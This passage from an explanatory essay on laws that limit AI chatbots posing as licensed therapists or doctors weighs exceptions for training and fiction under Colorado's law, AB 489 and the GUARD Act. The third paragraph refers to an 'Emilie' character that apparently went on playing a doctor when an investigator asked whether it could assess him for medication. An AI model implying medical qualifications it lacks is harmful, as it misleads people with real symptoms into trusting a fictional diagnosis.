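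That is a poor argument against banning the title, because the chatbot can give the same answers without it. Some patients might find a familiar role comforting, as several of MacNeill and colleagues' interviewees expected, and might not try a chatbot without one. But the company could describe the chatbot as "an AI program for anxiety" and explain how well it worked in trials.

Education is a better reason for an exception. A trainee therapist might practise with an AI that plays an experienced supervisor, and a history class might question a simulated Sigmund Freud. Colorado's law exempts accredited or approved training programmes, as long as nobody markets the tool for use with patients or the public and a qualified person reviews or controls any clinical content. This exemption covers the trainee, but not necessarily a museum that lets visitors talk to a simulated Freud.

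Fiction is harder to regulate because a character in a story can claim to be a surgeon without deceiving anyone. AB 489 may allow such claims, since it applies to wording that implies a real licence or a licensed human's advice. The GUARD Act has no exception for fiction, so a cautious company might remove every doctor from its role-playing games. Civil liberties groups have criticised the bill's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

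A narrower rule could let a character play a doctor until the user asks about their own health or sincerely asks whether the qualifications are real. Under this rule, the Emilie character would have had to stop playing a doctor when the investigator asked whether it could assess him for medication. But a model can't always tell a player's invented symptoms from a patient's real ones, so a company would have to decide how often to interrupt harmless stories to avoid giving someone with real symptoms a fictional doctor's diagnosis.
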